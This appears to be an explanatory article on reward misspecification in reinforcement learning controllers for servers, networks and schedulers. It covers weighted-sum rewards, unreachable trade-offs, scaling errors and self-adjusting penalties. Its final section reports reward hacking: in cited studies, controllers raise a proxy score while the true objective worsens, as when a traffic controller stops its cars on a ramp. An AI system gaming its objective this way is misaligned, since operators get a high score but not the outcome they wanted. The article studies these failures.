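# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning controllers: exploitable objectives and badly chosen weights

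## Reinforcement learning controllers and the reward functions they are given

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a long series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, a formula gives the outcome a numerical score, and training adjusts the program until its actions bring high scores. A reinforcement learning controller is a program trained this way that runs a machine or a network. Engineers have applied the method to cooling plants, server power, task schedulers, vehicles and mobile networks. In a mobile network, base stations typically use around 60–70% of the radio network's energy, according to *Energy Saving in 5G and Beyond Networks* (2026), and a controller can save some of that by switching stations off when few people are using them. The controller learns which stations to switch off through training, but people have to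 write the scoring formula, and any flaw in it can end up in the controller's behaviour.

At each step, the controller receives the state, a set of numbers describing the system at that moment, and outputs an action. The system moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a reward, one number for that step. Researchers call the learned rule from states to actions a policy, and the program that applies it an agent. Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, that control engineers describe the same arrangement in different terms. They call the agent the controller and the system it acts on the plant, and they minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, instead of maximising rewards.

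States and actions range from simple to elaborate. In *A Hierarchical Framework of Cloud Resource Allocation and Power Management* (2017), the controller of a single server chooses how long to wait before shutting it down, from a list of times that includes zero. In *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service*, Sun and Ding (2026) simulate a computing cluster that answers requests to a language model while raising and lowering its power draw to help balance the electricity grid. Their state includes the work waiting at each copy of the model, counts of late answers, current power, the power the grid operator is requesting, and recent errors in following that target. One layer of the controller sends each request to a copy of the model, and a second layer divides that copy's processing capacity among the requests in its queue.

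A run of such steps is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training seeks the highest expected return, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the controller maximises only the next reward, and near 1 it also gives weight to distant consequences. Murphy's rule of thumb is that a controller with γ = 1 − 1/T looks about T steps ahead, so with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 means about two seconds. A reward two seconds away is then weighted at roughly 36%, and one ten seconds away at less than 1%. If a server takes half a minute to wake up, a controller trained with those settings has almost no reason to wake it in time. The choice of γ is part of the objective, so Murphy leaves it to the designer, along with the reward function.

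The controller starts out acting more or less at random. The learning algorithm shifts it towards actions that preceded high returns, but keeps some randomness so that it can find better ones. Much of this happens in a simulator, where bad decisions use up only computing time, but where the controller also adapts to the simulator's errors. An engineer without a simulator may instead have months of logged states and actions from the old control system. Training on logs alone is called offline reinforcement learning, and *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026) applies it to power management. Logs contain only what the old system did, so the effect of any other action is a guess. Training on the live system removes the guesswork, but every bad trial affects real users.

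### The weighted sum

The standard algorithms need their goal as a single number per step. An operator usually has several goals, and the common way of getting from several to one is to add them up:

r = −a × (delay) − b × (power) − c × (limit broken)

Delay and power are measured at each step. The last term records whether, or how often, the system broke some limit. The weights a, b and c set how much each term counts. Robot builders also use weighted sums, with different terms. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) gives the general form as r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N, and notes that designers have no systematic procedure for tuning the weights or the terms.

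Designers have decent reasons for writing a task this way. A designer who specifies a reward needs to know how to rate a solution, but not how to find one, as Roy (2024) argues in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis. For problems like managing an energy grid, where nobody knows the best schedule, this greatly reduces the expert knowledge needed and leaves room for the controller to do better than its designers could. Adding is then the easiest way to combine ratings. Meters already report each term, and the weights seem easy to adjust. The 2017 server design, for example, varies one weight to trace the whole curve of trade-offs between average power and average delay. Standard algorithms also maximise a number and cannot directly take a rule such as "at most 2% of requests late", so the designer adds a penalty to the reward instead.

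The practice rests on the reward hypothesis, a conjecture that maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. Murphy thinks its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". An operator can mostly ignore that dispute, since the practical concern is whether anyone will manage to write down the right signal for a particular plant.

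Published reward functions vary considerably. The one in *Improving the Efficiency of a Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Power Management System* (2025), for a computing cluster, is close to the basic formula. It scales wasted energy and job waiting time and combines them using two weights that sum to 1. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts the capacity of a network service. Its reward gives delay a weight of 0.55. The delay term is at its maximum up to 20 ms, falls linearly until 50 ms and carries a sharp penalty beyond that. In *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026), tasks can run nearby or in a distant data centre. A task that meets its time limit earns 1, and each use of the data centre subtracts 0.1. When the operator's own weights serve as penalties, a missed limit subtracts 10 or 2, depending on the class of task.

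In *K8S Power Irrigation* (2026), where the controller sets processor frequencies, the reward falls as delay moves away from the target in either direction, so responding faster than the target is also penalized. A bonus for low frequencies applies only while the system meets its delay limit. Sun and Ding's reward has three weighted terms, for following the grid's target, for late answers and for requests completed on time. The lateness term contains two more weights, which makes five in total for what an operator would probably describe as two goals.

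### An invented server with three speeds

In a simpler, made-up example, a server can run at three speeds, and a request is late if it takes more than 80 ms. The operator wants to use as little power as possible while keeping late requests to at most 2%. In the last column, "limit broken" is the share of requests that are late.

| Speed | Average delay | Power | Requests late | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
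| Slow | 100 ms | 40 W | 100% | −100a − 40b − c |
| Middle | 70 ms | 75 W | 1% | −70a − 75b − 0.01c |
| Fast | 40 ms | 100 W | 0% | −40a − 100b |

If the controller must pick one speed and hold it, the right answer is plainly the middle one. Slow is cheapest and breaks the limit on every request. Fast meets the limit with 25 W to spare that the operator would rather not pay for. (Dropping to slow for one request in a hundred would just about stay within the 2% and save a third of a watt, which the example can ignore for now.)

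The true objective is what the operator wants, whether or not it is written down. The formula in the last column is a proxy reward, which is what the controller actually maximises. The formula omits the 2% figure and includes average delay, although the operator never asked for a low average and gains nothing when a request takes 40 ms instead of 70 ms. Whether the middle speed earns the highest proxy reward depends entirely on a, b and c.

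The 2% is a service limit, a bound of the kind companies promise in service-level agreements (SLAs). The formula treats it as a soft constraint, which the controller can break at a penalty of c. A hard constraint works outside the reward, by forbidding actions. The operator could delete the slow setting from the controller's list, and no choice of weights would bring it back. Only actions can be forbidden this way, so an operator who wants to rule out an outcome such as lateness has to know which actions cause it. Sun and Ding's cluster has both kinds of constraint. The shares of capacity the controller allocates must add up to the machine's total, whatever the reward, while the limits on answer time enter as penalties.

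Many hand-written rewards also include reward shaping, which is extra reward that guides learning but is not part of the true objective. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe the reward a learner receives as the sum of the true reward and the shaping reward. Designers are most tempted to add shaping when feedback comes late. In Sun and Ding's cluster, the controller makes decisions at intervals of milliseconds, but grid targets typically change every two to four seconds, and the score for following a target arrives only at the end of that longer interval. Sun and Ding therefore have to work out which of the many decisions in between deserved the credit. They also give a small bonus for each request completed on time, to encourage early completion.

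Shaping can change which behaviour is best. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing program that gets a small reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In a form of shaping known to be safe, the designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory these bonuses cancel in pairs, since the controller loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. The remainder depends on the starting state (and on the final one, if the run ends, where designers can set the potential to zero), so the controller cannot collect more by cycling through the same states.

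*Learning to Remember* includes the demand forecast in the controller's state but not in its reward. Penalizing departures from the forecast would have pulled the controller away from its delay and efficiency goals and penalized it for the spare capacity that rising demand requires.

The delay term in the invented server's reward is arguably shaping too, because it gives the controller a direction to move in before any request is late. But the formula doesn't mark the term as a hint, so the controller will trade power use against it as it would against any other term.

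### Wrong weights, wrong quantity, wrong scope

Reward misspecification is any difference between the proxy reward and the true objective that changes which behaviour is best. Doubling all three weights changes the reward but not the best speed, so it is not misspecification. *K8S Power Irrigation* scores processor frequency instead of watts, which is harmless as long as the two rank the controller's options in the same order.

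Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort the harmful differences into three kinds and illustrate each with road traffic.

- **Wrong weights**, or misweighting: the city cares about commute time and about hard acceleration, which raises emissions, and the reward counts acceleration for too little.
- **Wrong quantity**, which they call ontological misspecification: the reward measures congestion by the average speed of vehicles when the city cares about average commute time.
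- **Wrong scope**: the city monitors speeds only on highways, and congestion moves to the local streets.

The server can go wrong in the same ways. Its c may be too small. Its reward may track average delay when the promise was about the share of late requests. Or the monitoring may count late requests only during office hours, so running slowly at night is not penalized.

The kinds of misspecification overlap. Omitting a term is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero, yet Pan and colleagues classify a reward that ignores political cost in a simulated epidemic as a wrong quantity. The distinction is still useful because the repairs differ. Retuning can correct a wrong weight, but if the reward relies on a highway sensor, retuning cannot make that sensor measure traffic on a side street.

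Even careful engineers can misspecify a reward. Pan and colleagues observe that designers settle for proxies because they are easier to measure or optimise than the real goal. Roy adds that designers test a reward by imagining particular situations. More care would not remove this problem, because a controller exploring a large system will reach situations the designer never imagined, where the same formula can reward the wrong thing. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and effects on everyone outside the car, all of which somebody must measure and combine into one number. A server or a cooling plant is easier because there are fewer parties to satisfy and meters for most of what matters, but the designer still needs a way to set the weights.

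When the weights or terms of a reward function are wrong, the controller tends to fail in one of two ways. The first is exploitation, usually called reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true objective gets worse. For example, a server may run slow all day because the power it saves outweighs a small penalty c on every request. The second is excess caution. If c is large enough, the penalty for the 1% of requests that are late at middle speed outweighs the 25 W saved by not running fast, so the server runs fast around the clock to avoid a risk the operator had already agreed to accept. This failure is harder to notice because no limit is broken and no customer complains, and the only sign may be the electricity bill.

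## What the weights in a reward function commit the controller to

Doubling all three weights in the hypothetical server's reward leaves the best speed unchanged, so only their ratios affect behaviour. If a is 2 per millisecond and b is 1 per watt, cutting the average delay by 1 ms raises the reward if it takes less than 2 W of extra power and lowers it if it takes more. The ratio a/b therefore sets the trade-off between power and delay, here 2 W per ms, even if the designer never thought in those units when choosing the weights.

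The rewards below leave out the penalty for late requests (c = 0) and keep b at 1.

| Exchange rate (a/b) | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 W per ms | −90 | −110 | −120 |
| 0.9 W per ms | −130 | −138 | −136 |
| 1 W per ms | −140 | −145 | −140 |
| 1.1 W per ms | −150 | −152 | −144 |
| 2 W per ms | −240 | −215 | −180 |

Slow scores best at any exchange rate below 1 W per ms, and fast scores best at any rate above it. The middle speed, which the operator wants, never scores best. Going from slow to middle saves 30 ms for 35 W, or about 1.17 W per ms. Going from middle to fast saves another 30 ms for only 25 W, or about 0.83 W per ms. So any exchange rate high enough to justify leaving slow also justifies going all the way to fast. A designer who raises *a* in small steps sees no effect until the rate passes 1 W per ms, and then power jumps from 40 W to 100 W.

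Restoring the penalty for late requests makes the middle speed reachable. With a = 0 and b = 1, the controller picks it for any c between about 35 and 2,500, or 0.35 W to 25 W per percentage point of late requests, so the designer could misjudge c badly and still get the right speed. The delay term, which seemed a harmless hint, narrows this range. At a = 0.5, c has to lie between about 20 and 1,000, and at a = 0.8 between about 11 and 100. When a is above roughly 0.83, no value of c works, because the lower average delay alone is enough to justify running fast.

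### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

The trouble with the middle speed comes from a general property of weighted sums. On a chart with average delay on the horizontal axis and power on the vertical axis, each speed is a dot, and better options lie towards the lower left. Points with the same reward lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the exchange rate. The best option is the first dot this equal-reward line touches as it moves outwards from the lower left corner with its slope fixed. The line joining slow and fast passes through 70 ms and 70 W. The middle speed, at 70 ms and 75 W, lies just above that line, so the equal-reward line always reaches slow or fast first. If the middle speed used only 60 W, it would lie below the line joining slow and fast, and any rate between 0.67 and 1.33 W per ms would select it.

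The Pareto front is the set of options that cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on another. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) shows geometrically that weighted sums can reach every part of the front only if it is convex, which here means that it bulges towards the corner where all goals are best met. It also shows why reachable options can be hard to hit. The weight is tied to the slope of the front, so evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced results. A small change in a weight moves the controller a long way where the front is nearly straight, while many different weights give almost the same behaviour where it bends sharply.

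When the trade-off curve between two objectives bends sharply, a wide range of relative weights should lead to settings near the corner, which helps a designer who is unsure what weights to choose. Some real machines have such curves. *Taming and Controlling Performance and Energy Trade-offs Automatically in Network Applications* (Dong, Awad and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 340 combinations of processor speed and packet batching on a server, and the best trade-offs between response time and energy formed L-shaped curves.

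*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested the opposite case in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). In the test problem, a submarine looks for treasure. More distant treasure is worth more, but each move subtracts a point, and the ten best trade-offs lie on a front that curves in the direction weighted sums handle badly. Shah and Jeewa trained a controller with each of eleven weightings, from all treasure to all speed, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The weighted sums found only two of the ten trade-offs, the nearest treasure and the farthest. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps the goals separate during training, found nine.

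The Chebyshev score measures how far an option falls short of an ideal point on each goal and counts only the largest weighted shortfall. It found three trade-offs in the first test. But in a second test, with three goals and an unknown front, the plain weighted sum found more than the Chebyshev score did, so the better method depends on the shape of the front. Neither was efficient, since 64 weightings gave no more than 14 distinct solutions. Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle the number of states in that test.

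A controller that can switch between options may not need the ones that weights miss. If the server alternates between slow and fast, it averages 70 ms of delay and 70 W of power, which matches the middle speed on delay and saves 5 W. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example with three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two goals. Alternating between the first two beats repeating the third on both goals whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. The survey also contains a proof that, where mixing is allowed, some mixture of the options weights can select does at least as well as any option they miss.

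On the server, however, the alternating controller makes half of all requests late. Every slow request takes 100 ms, and the fast ones don't help the customers who waited. Skipping the middle speed was right for average delay and power, but the mistake was scoring average delay when the promise was about individual requests. Mixing can also be unacceptable for other reasons, as in the survey's example of medical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy by coin toss may be inappropriate however good the averages are.

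Weighted sums are exactly right when outside prices exist. In another of the survey's examples, a mining company sells several minerals by the kilo, so their market prices serve as the weights in the sum. But suppose the company can mine one mineral at one site, another at a second, or a smaller amount of both at a third. The owner prefers the third because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If the third site yields little enough, no set of prices would make it earn the most revenue, so the owner's preference, though sensible, isn't a preference over total revenue.

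A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by applying a nonlinear function to a term before adding it to the others. The penalty for late requests is an example, since it is zero for delays up to 80 ms and then jumps. Standard algorithms can handle such a term because they compute it at each step and then sum the results. Applying a nonlinear function to the total of a run is harder. The Chebyshev score, for example, is the largest shortfall from an ideal point, here 40 ms and 40 W, with 1 W counting the same as 1 ms. The shortfall is 60 for slow, 35 for middle and 60 for fast, so the middle speed is best. For the alternating controller, it is 60 at every step but only 30 when computed from the controller's averages, which would beat the middle speed. A limit such as "at most 2% late over the month" also applies to the total, so no fixed score per request captures it fully.

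The cheapest way for the server to stay within the operator's 2% limit is to run at the middle speed and drop to slow for about one request in a hundred. A weighted sum gives any mixture the average of its parts' scores, so this mixture can be best only if slow and middle score the same. With a = 0 and b = 1, they tie at c ≈ 35.35, but running slow all day then scores just as well.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) use such limits to dispute an argument by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. Silver and colleagues had offered weighted combinations as one way to represent several goals. Vamplew and colleagues reply that no linear weighting favours trade-offs in the hollow parts of a front, and that a strict order of priorities can't be written as a single number. For example, an operator might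 want the fewest possible late requests and consider power only as a tie-breaker, but with any finite c, a large enough power saving will outweigh additional late requests.

That last objection matters little in practice for a server with three speeds, because the designer can set c higher than any saving the machine could make. The other argument matters more to an operator whose priorities change. A controller that learns about each goal separately can adapt to new priorities almost at once, while one that has only received the combined number has to learn again.

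### Weights set by units and scaling

Even where suitable weights exist, a designer can set unsuitable ones by accident. If the server records delay in seconds and both weights are 1, the reward penalizes an extra second of delay only as much as an extra watt of power, which is 0.001 W per ms. If the reward includes only delay and power, the controller will then run the server slowly, whatever the designer meant by equal weights.

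The controller that Dong and colleagues built shows how much can depend on this. It uses Bayesian optimisation, not reinforcement learning. It tries a setting on the live server, measures the result and uses what it has learned to choose the next setting, and after about 30 trials it keeps the setting with the lowest penalty until the next search. The controller calculates the penalty as follows:

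penalty = energy × max(latency − limit + 1, 1)

Latency here is the time within which, for example, 99% of requests finish. With a limit of 500 microseconds and a measured latency of 600, the formula multiplies energy by 101. If an engineer entered the same latencies in milliseconds, the multiplier would be only 0.6 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.1, because the "+ 1" means one unit of latency, whatever the unit. A setting that halves energy use loses its advantage once it exceeds the limit by one microsecond if latency is entered in microseconds, but with milliseconds it would keep some of that advantage even at 1.4 ms, almost three times the limit.

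Dong and colleagues used microseconds, and their controller saved up to 50% of the server's energy under the 500-microsecond limit. When they removed energy from the penalty, setting its weight to zero, the controller cut the slowest response times by up to 30% but used up to 40% more energy. The machine and the search method were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the formula.

Dividing each quantity by a reference value removes the units, but the reference values then act as weights. Suppose the designer divides power by the 200 W rating of the server's power supply, divides delay by the time after which requests are abandoned, and gives each term a weight of 0.5. With a cut-off of 1,000 ms, the exchange rate is 0.2 W per ms and the server runs slow. If a colleague shortens the cut-off to 100 ms, the rate becomes 2 W per ms and the server runs fast, even though both weights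 are still 0.5. A published weight, such as the 0.55 that *Learning to Remember* gives to delay, is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of each term.

Changing the length of a step can have the same effect. If a reward subtracts average watts and the number of late requests in each step, lengthening the step from one second to ten doesn't change the average watts but multiplies the late requests per step by about ten. Each late request still reduces the total reward by the same amount, but saving a watt for a minute now adds only a tenth as much. Measuring energy per step instead of average power would keep the trade-off between energy and late requests the same.

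### A bonus that changes the price of a late task

A designer can catch a unit error by reading the code, but a trained controller that performs badly is harder to diagnose because poor weights and poor learning can produce the same symptoms. Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru separated these two causes in *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum* by building four simulated systems small enough to solve exactly.

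In each system, devices send one task per step, and the controller places it on a nearby server (an edge node) or in the data centre. The simplest system has two equal edge nodes and two classes of task: critical tasks, which must finish within 50 ms, and analytics tasks, which must finish within 90 ms. A task takes 30 ms at an empty node, 45 ms behind one waiting task and 60 ms behind two. Tasks sent to the data centre always miss their limit. Work arrives roughly as fast as the nodes can process it, so queues build up unless the controller sacrifices some tasks.

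The operator gives critical tasks a weight of 10 and analytics tasks a weight of 2, and half the tasks are in each class. The true objective is therefore to minimise J = 5v₁ + v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the shares of critical and analytics tasks that miss their limits.

Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards. It starts at the last of the run's 200 steps and finds the action with the best score for each possible state. It then moves back one step and does the same, adding the expected score from all later steps, until it reaches the start. Scoring actions by J gives the true optimum. Scoring them by a reward function gives the policy that a perfect learner of that reward would reach, so if this policy does badly on J, the reward function is the cause. Even the largest system, with 3.9 million states, took about 0.3 seconds to solve, compared with more than a minute to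 train one controller.

In the reward that Golla and colleagues examined, a late task costs w + 1, because the controller pays the penalty w and also misses the bonus of 1 for meeting the limit. Over a run of T tasks,

expected return = T − T × Σ p(w + 1)v − 0.1 × (tasks sent to the data centre)

The sum runs over the classes, where p is each class's share of the tasks and v is its miss rate. The T at the front is the same for every policy, so apart from the small data-centre charge, the best policy depends only on the miss rates weighted by p(w + 1). The penalties of 10 and 2 therefore act as 11 and 3, so the operator's ratio of 5:1 shrinks to about 3.7:1. The derivation assumes that the controller can't influence how many tasks of each class arrive, but otherwise it doesn't depend on the details of the queues.

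The correction multiplies the operator's weights by a common factor and then subtracts the bonus. Golla and colleagues use a factor of 7/6, which gives penalties of 10.67 and 1.33 and keeps their average at 6. Adding the bonus back gives 11.67 and 2.33, a ratio of 5:1. Removing the bonus and keeping 10 and 2 would also work.

They compared these rewards with a class-blind one, which gives a penalty of 6 for any missed task. The table shows how far J would be above its lowest possible value if a learner optimized each reward perfectly. Figures in brackets are for a discount factor of 0.99.

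| System | Class-blind | Operator's weights | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal nodes, two classes | 95.2% (95.2%) | 1.0% (3.3%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| Three unequal nodes, two classes | 64.6% (115.5%) | 1.1% (1.7%) | 0.1% (0.8%) |
| Three unequal nodes, three classes | 116.2% (169.7%) | 10.4% (10.5%) | 0.0% (0.1%) |
| Four unequal nodes, three classes | 118.2% (174.0%) | 4.9% (5.5%) | 0.1% (4.1%) |

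Without discounting, the class-blind reward leads to a cost 65% to 118% above the optimum, even with perfect learning. It minimises the total number of missed tasks, regardless of how much each class matters to the operator. The uncorrected weights lead to a cost at most 10.4% above the optimum, and the corrected weights at most 0.13%. The remaining 0.13% or less comes from the charge for using the data centre.

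In the simplest system, changing the penalty ratio from 5:1 to 3.7:1 does little harm: the perfect learner misses 2.4% of critical tasks instead of 2.1%, and 14.3% of analytics tasks instead of 15.8%. The harm is greater when the smallest penalty is about as large as the bonus. In the system with three classes, the bonus raises the operator's weights from 10, 4 and 1 to 11, 5 and 2. The top class then counts for 5.5 times as much as the bottom one, instead of ten times.

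Golla and colleagues also varied the ratio in the simplest system while holding the average penalty at 6. The uncorrected reward stayed within 1.5% of the optimum up to a ratio of 10:1, but was 27% above it at 50:1, which the bonus reduces to about 10:1. The class-blind reward was already 17% above the optimum at 2:1, and 589% above it at 50:1. The corrected reward was within 1% of the optimum even at 50:1, although its penalty for a missed analytics task had become negative, at about −0.73. The controller therefore receives 0.73 for a late task, which is still less than the 1 it receives for a punctual one.

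A bonus for punctuality can distort the priorities set by a reward's penalties, and other published designs include one. Golla and colleagues point to a 2026 scheduler by Yamsani and Chenna Reddy, which has Gold, Silver and Bronze service tiers. Its formula adds a success bonus to penalties that differ by tier, so a perfect learner would treat the tiers as closer in priority than the operator intended. If all tasks have the same penalty, the bonus only rescales the whole reward and doesn't cause this problem.

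Discounting also reduces the weight of later misses. With a factor of 0.99, a miss 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A task placed on an edge node now can delay a critical task several steps later, which is probably why discounting makes some policies worse. With the corrected reward, the effect was small except in the largest system, where the gap rose from 0.1% to 4.1%. With the class-blind reward, results got much worse in all three larger systems.

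### How trained controllers compare with perfect ones

Golla and colleagues then trained controllers, mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They recorded each trained network's preferred action in every state in a table and scored the table with the exact model, so the results contain no noise from testing. The figures below are averages over ten random seeds in the simplest system.

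| Policy | Critical missed | Analytics missed | All missed | Above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 2.1% | 15.8% | 8.9% | 0% |
| PPO, class-blind | 11.3% | 0.2% | 5.8% | 117% |
| PPO, operator's weights | 2.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% | 11% |
| PPO, corrected | 2.7% | 14.8% | 8.8% | 9% |

The class-blind controllers have the lowest overall miss rate of the three, so an operator who looked only at that figure would pick the worst controller for the stated priorities. The corrected weights did not perform statistically significantly better than the operator's own. With perfect learning, the correction would gain only 1% in this system, far less than the difference between training runs.

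The choice of algorithm mattered at least as much. With the operator's weights, the older deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm ended up 26% above the optimum. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) ended up 262% above it and missed 18.1% of critical tasks. A perfect learner of the same reward would miss 2.4%, but an engineer who saw only the A2C result might well conclude that the critical penalty was too low.

Poor learning accounts for most of the loss in the three larger systems too. PPO with the operator's or the corrected weights finished 41% to 76% above the optimum on average. In the largest system, the controllers missed 2.6% of critical tasks, against 1.0% for the optimum, and these extra misses made up more than 80% of the gap. The corrected critical penalty was already almost exactly right, so the extra misses were not a reason to raise it. Training ten times longer didn't help, leaving the controllers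 102% above the optimum with the operator's weights and 75% above with the corrected ones.

A hand-written rule did better. It restricts each class to certain nodes and rejects less important tasks when queues are long, and it came within 21% to 31% of the optimum in the larger systems. In the two of those systems with three classes, it beat every PPO controller trained for the standard time. The comparison is a little unfair, since Golla and colleagues tuned the rule on the exact model, which the learning algorithms did not have. Still, a controller compared only with naive rules and a class-blind version of itself would have looked strong.

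Golla and colleagues also changed the simplest system after training, for instance by slowing the nodes or adding traffic. PPO controllers trained with the operator's weights were then 6% to 27% above the new optimum, while class-blind ones were 99% to 229% above it. The old optimal policy was up to 23% above it, because it had been computed from a model that no longer matched the system. All four systems are synthetic, with simple queues and no energy costs, so the percentages are a poor guide to the size of the losses in a real data centre.

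### Penalties that adjust themselves

Some designers let the weights change during training or operation, raising the penalty for whatever limit the system is breaking. This also changes the exchange rates between objectives, sometimes in ways that are hard to see. *SLA-MORL* (Mostafa, Mohan and Wang, 2025) describes a controller that allocates processors to machine-learning jobs. In its balanced mode, the weights are 0.3 for time, 0.3 for cost and 0.4 for how fully the job uses its processors. When a job's time-limit violation reaches maximum severity, the controller adds 0.5 to the time weight and rescales all three to sum to 1. The weights become 0.53, 0.20 and 0.27, so time goes from counting as much as cost to counting about 2.7 times as much.

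Mostafa and colleagues report a 73.4% improvement in keeping to service limits compared with static processor allocations. This figure doesn't show how much adjusting the weights contributed, because the comparison wasn't with the same controller under fixed weights.

Golla and colleagues tested adjustable penalties more directly by rebuilding Yamsani and Chenna Reddy's scheduler in their simplest system. After each task, the penalty for its class rises if more than 5% of that class's recent tasks were late, and falls if fewer were. The original description omits the starting penalties, the number of recent tasks to count and the size of each adjustment, so Golla and colleagues had to choose them. They started the penalties at the operator's 10 and 2, counted the last 200 tasks and tried two adjustment sizes.

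No policy can meet both 5% targets in this system. Dynamic programming shows that 0.62v₁ + 0.38v₂ is at least 0.059 for every policy, and two miss rates of 5% would give only 0.05. Because at least one class was always over its target, the penalties kept rising. The analytics penalty grew most in relative terms, from 2 to between 4.9 and 24.1 depending on the version, while the critical penalty ended between 11.0 and 37.8. With the bonus included, missing a critical task lowered the reward only 1.5 to 2 times as much as missing an analytics task, although the operator had asked for five times.

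The resulting controllers missed 5.6% to 7.1% of critical tasks and were 38% to 58% above the optimum. They performed better than controllers using the class-blind reward, but clearly worse than those with the penalties left at 10 and 2. The scheduler in effect overrode the operator's priorities because it treated two impossible targets as equally urgent.

The adjustment did much less damage when the controller could meet the target. Golla and colleagues trained a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts to meet a set limit. They fixed the analytics penalty at 2 and limited critical misses to 2.1%, the rate the optimal policy achieves. The critical penalty rose from 10 to 13.7. With the bonus included, a critical miss then weighed 4.9 times as much as an analytics miss, close to the operator's 5:1 ratio. These controllers were 10% above the optimum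 on average, about the same as with fixed weights. They missed 2.6% of critical tasks, and only one of the ten met the limit, partly because the penalty rose too slowly during training. In the largest system, the same method was 68% above the optimum, and none of the ten controllers met both of their limits.

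## How controllers exploit a reward that measures the wrong thing

When a reward measures the wrong quantity, training can raise the measurement without helping the operator at all, whereas a reward with badly chosen weights may still contain the right quantities. Designers choose proxies that normally track what they want. On an ordinary road, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a learning algorithm tries behaviour that no ordinary driver would and keeps whatever scores higher, so it can end up in situations where a higher average speed no longer means a shorter journey.

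In an example that later papers often cite, Pan and colleagues simulated a highway with a ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, in which they drive as fast as possible but slow down when close to the car in front. A trained controller set the acceleration of a few automated cars, based on the positions and speeds of those cars and the ones just ahead and behind. The true objective included short commutes, but the proxy reward used the average speed of all vehicles instead of commute time.

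Suppose ten cars are driving on the highway at 30 metres per second, and an eleventh merges from the ramp and slows everyone to an average of 25. If the eleventh car stops on the ramp instead, the average is 27.3, so the proxy scores stopping higher than merging. With only four cars on the highway, stopping would give an average of 24, and merging would score higher. The exploit therefore depends on the highway cars outnumbering the ones on the ramp by enough.

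In the simulation, controllers with small neural networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Stopping the cars raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck. Stopping a car doesn't obviously require a large network, so size may have mattered more for how well training worked than for what the controller could represent.

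### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

The merging car was one of nine cases in Pan and colleagues' study, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe as the first peer-reviewed study they know of to focus specifically on reward hacking. Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated systems: road traffic, an epidemic, a patient with type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. They trained controllers on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one. For each reward they varied the width and depth of the networks, changing the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude depending on the system.

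| System | Fault in the proxy reward | Kind | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration counts too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes count too little | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Quantity | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Health counts too little | Weights | No |
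| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Quantity | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Quantity | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Quantity | Yes, gradually |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly. These five included one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four that measured the wrong quantity, and the only one with the wrong scope. This suggests that a wrong quantity may be more dangerous than a wrong weight, but nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish this.

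In the epidemic simulator, which models the population of Austin, Texas, the controller receives test results each day but not the true number of infections, and decides whether to tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions, which have five stages. The proxy reward combines public health with the economic harm of restrictions, and the true reward also includes political cost. Larger controllers imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy reward rose. But the restrictions were strict when the public could see few signs of an epidemic, and the true reward penalises this as a political cost. Many health officials would probably prefer the larger controllers. Their behaviour counts as a failure only if the political cost is real and the designer left it out by mistake.

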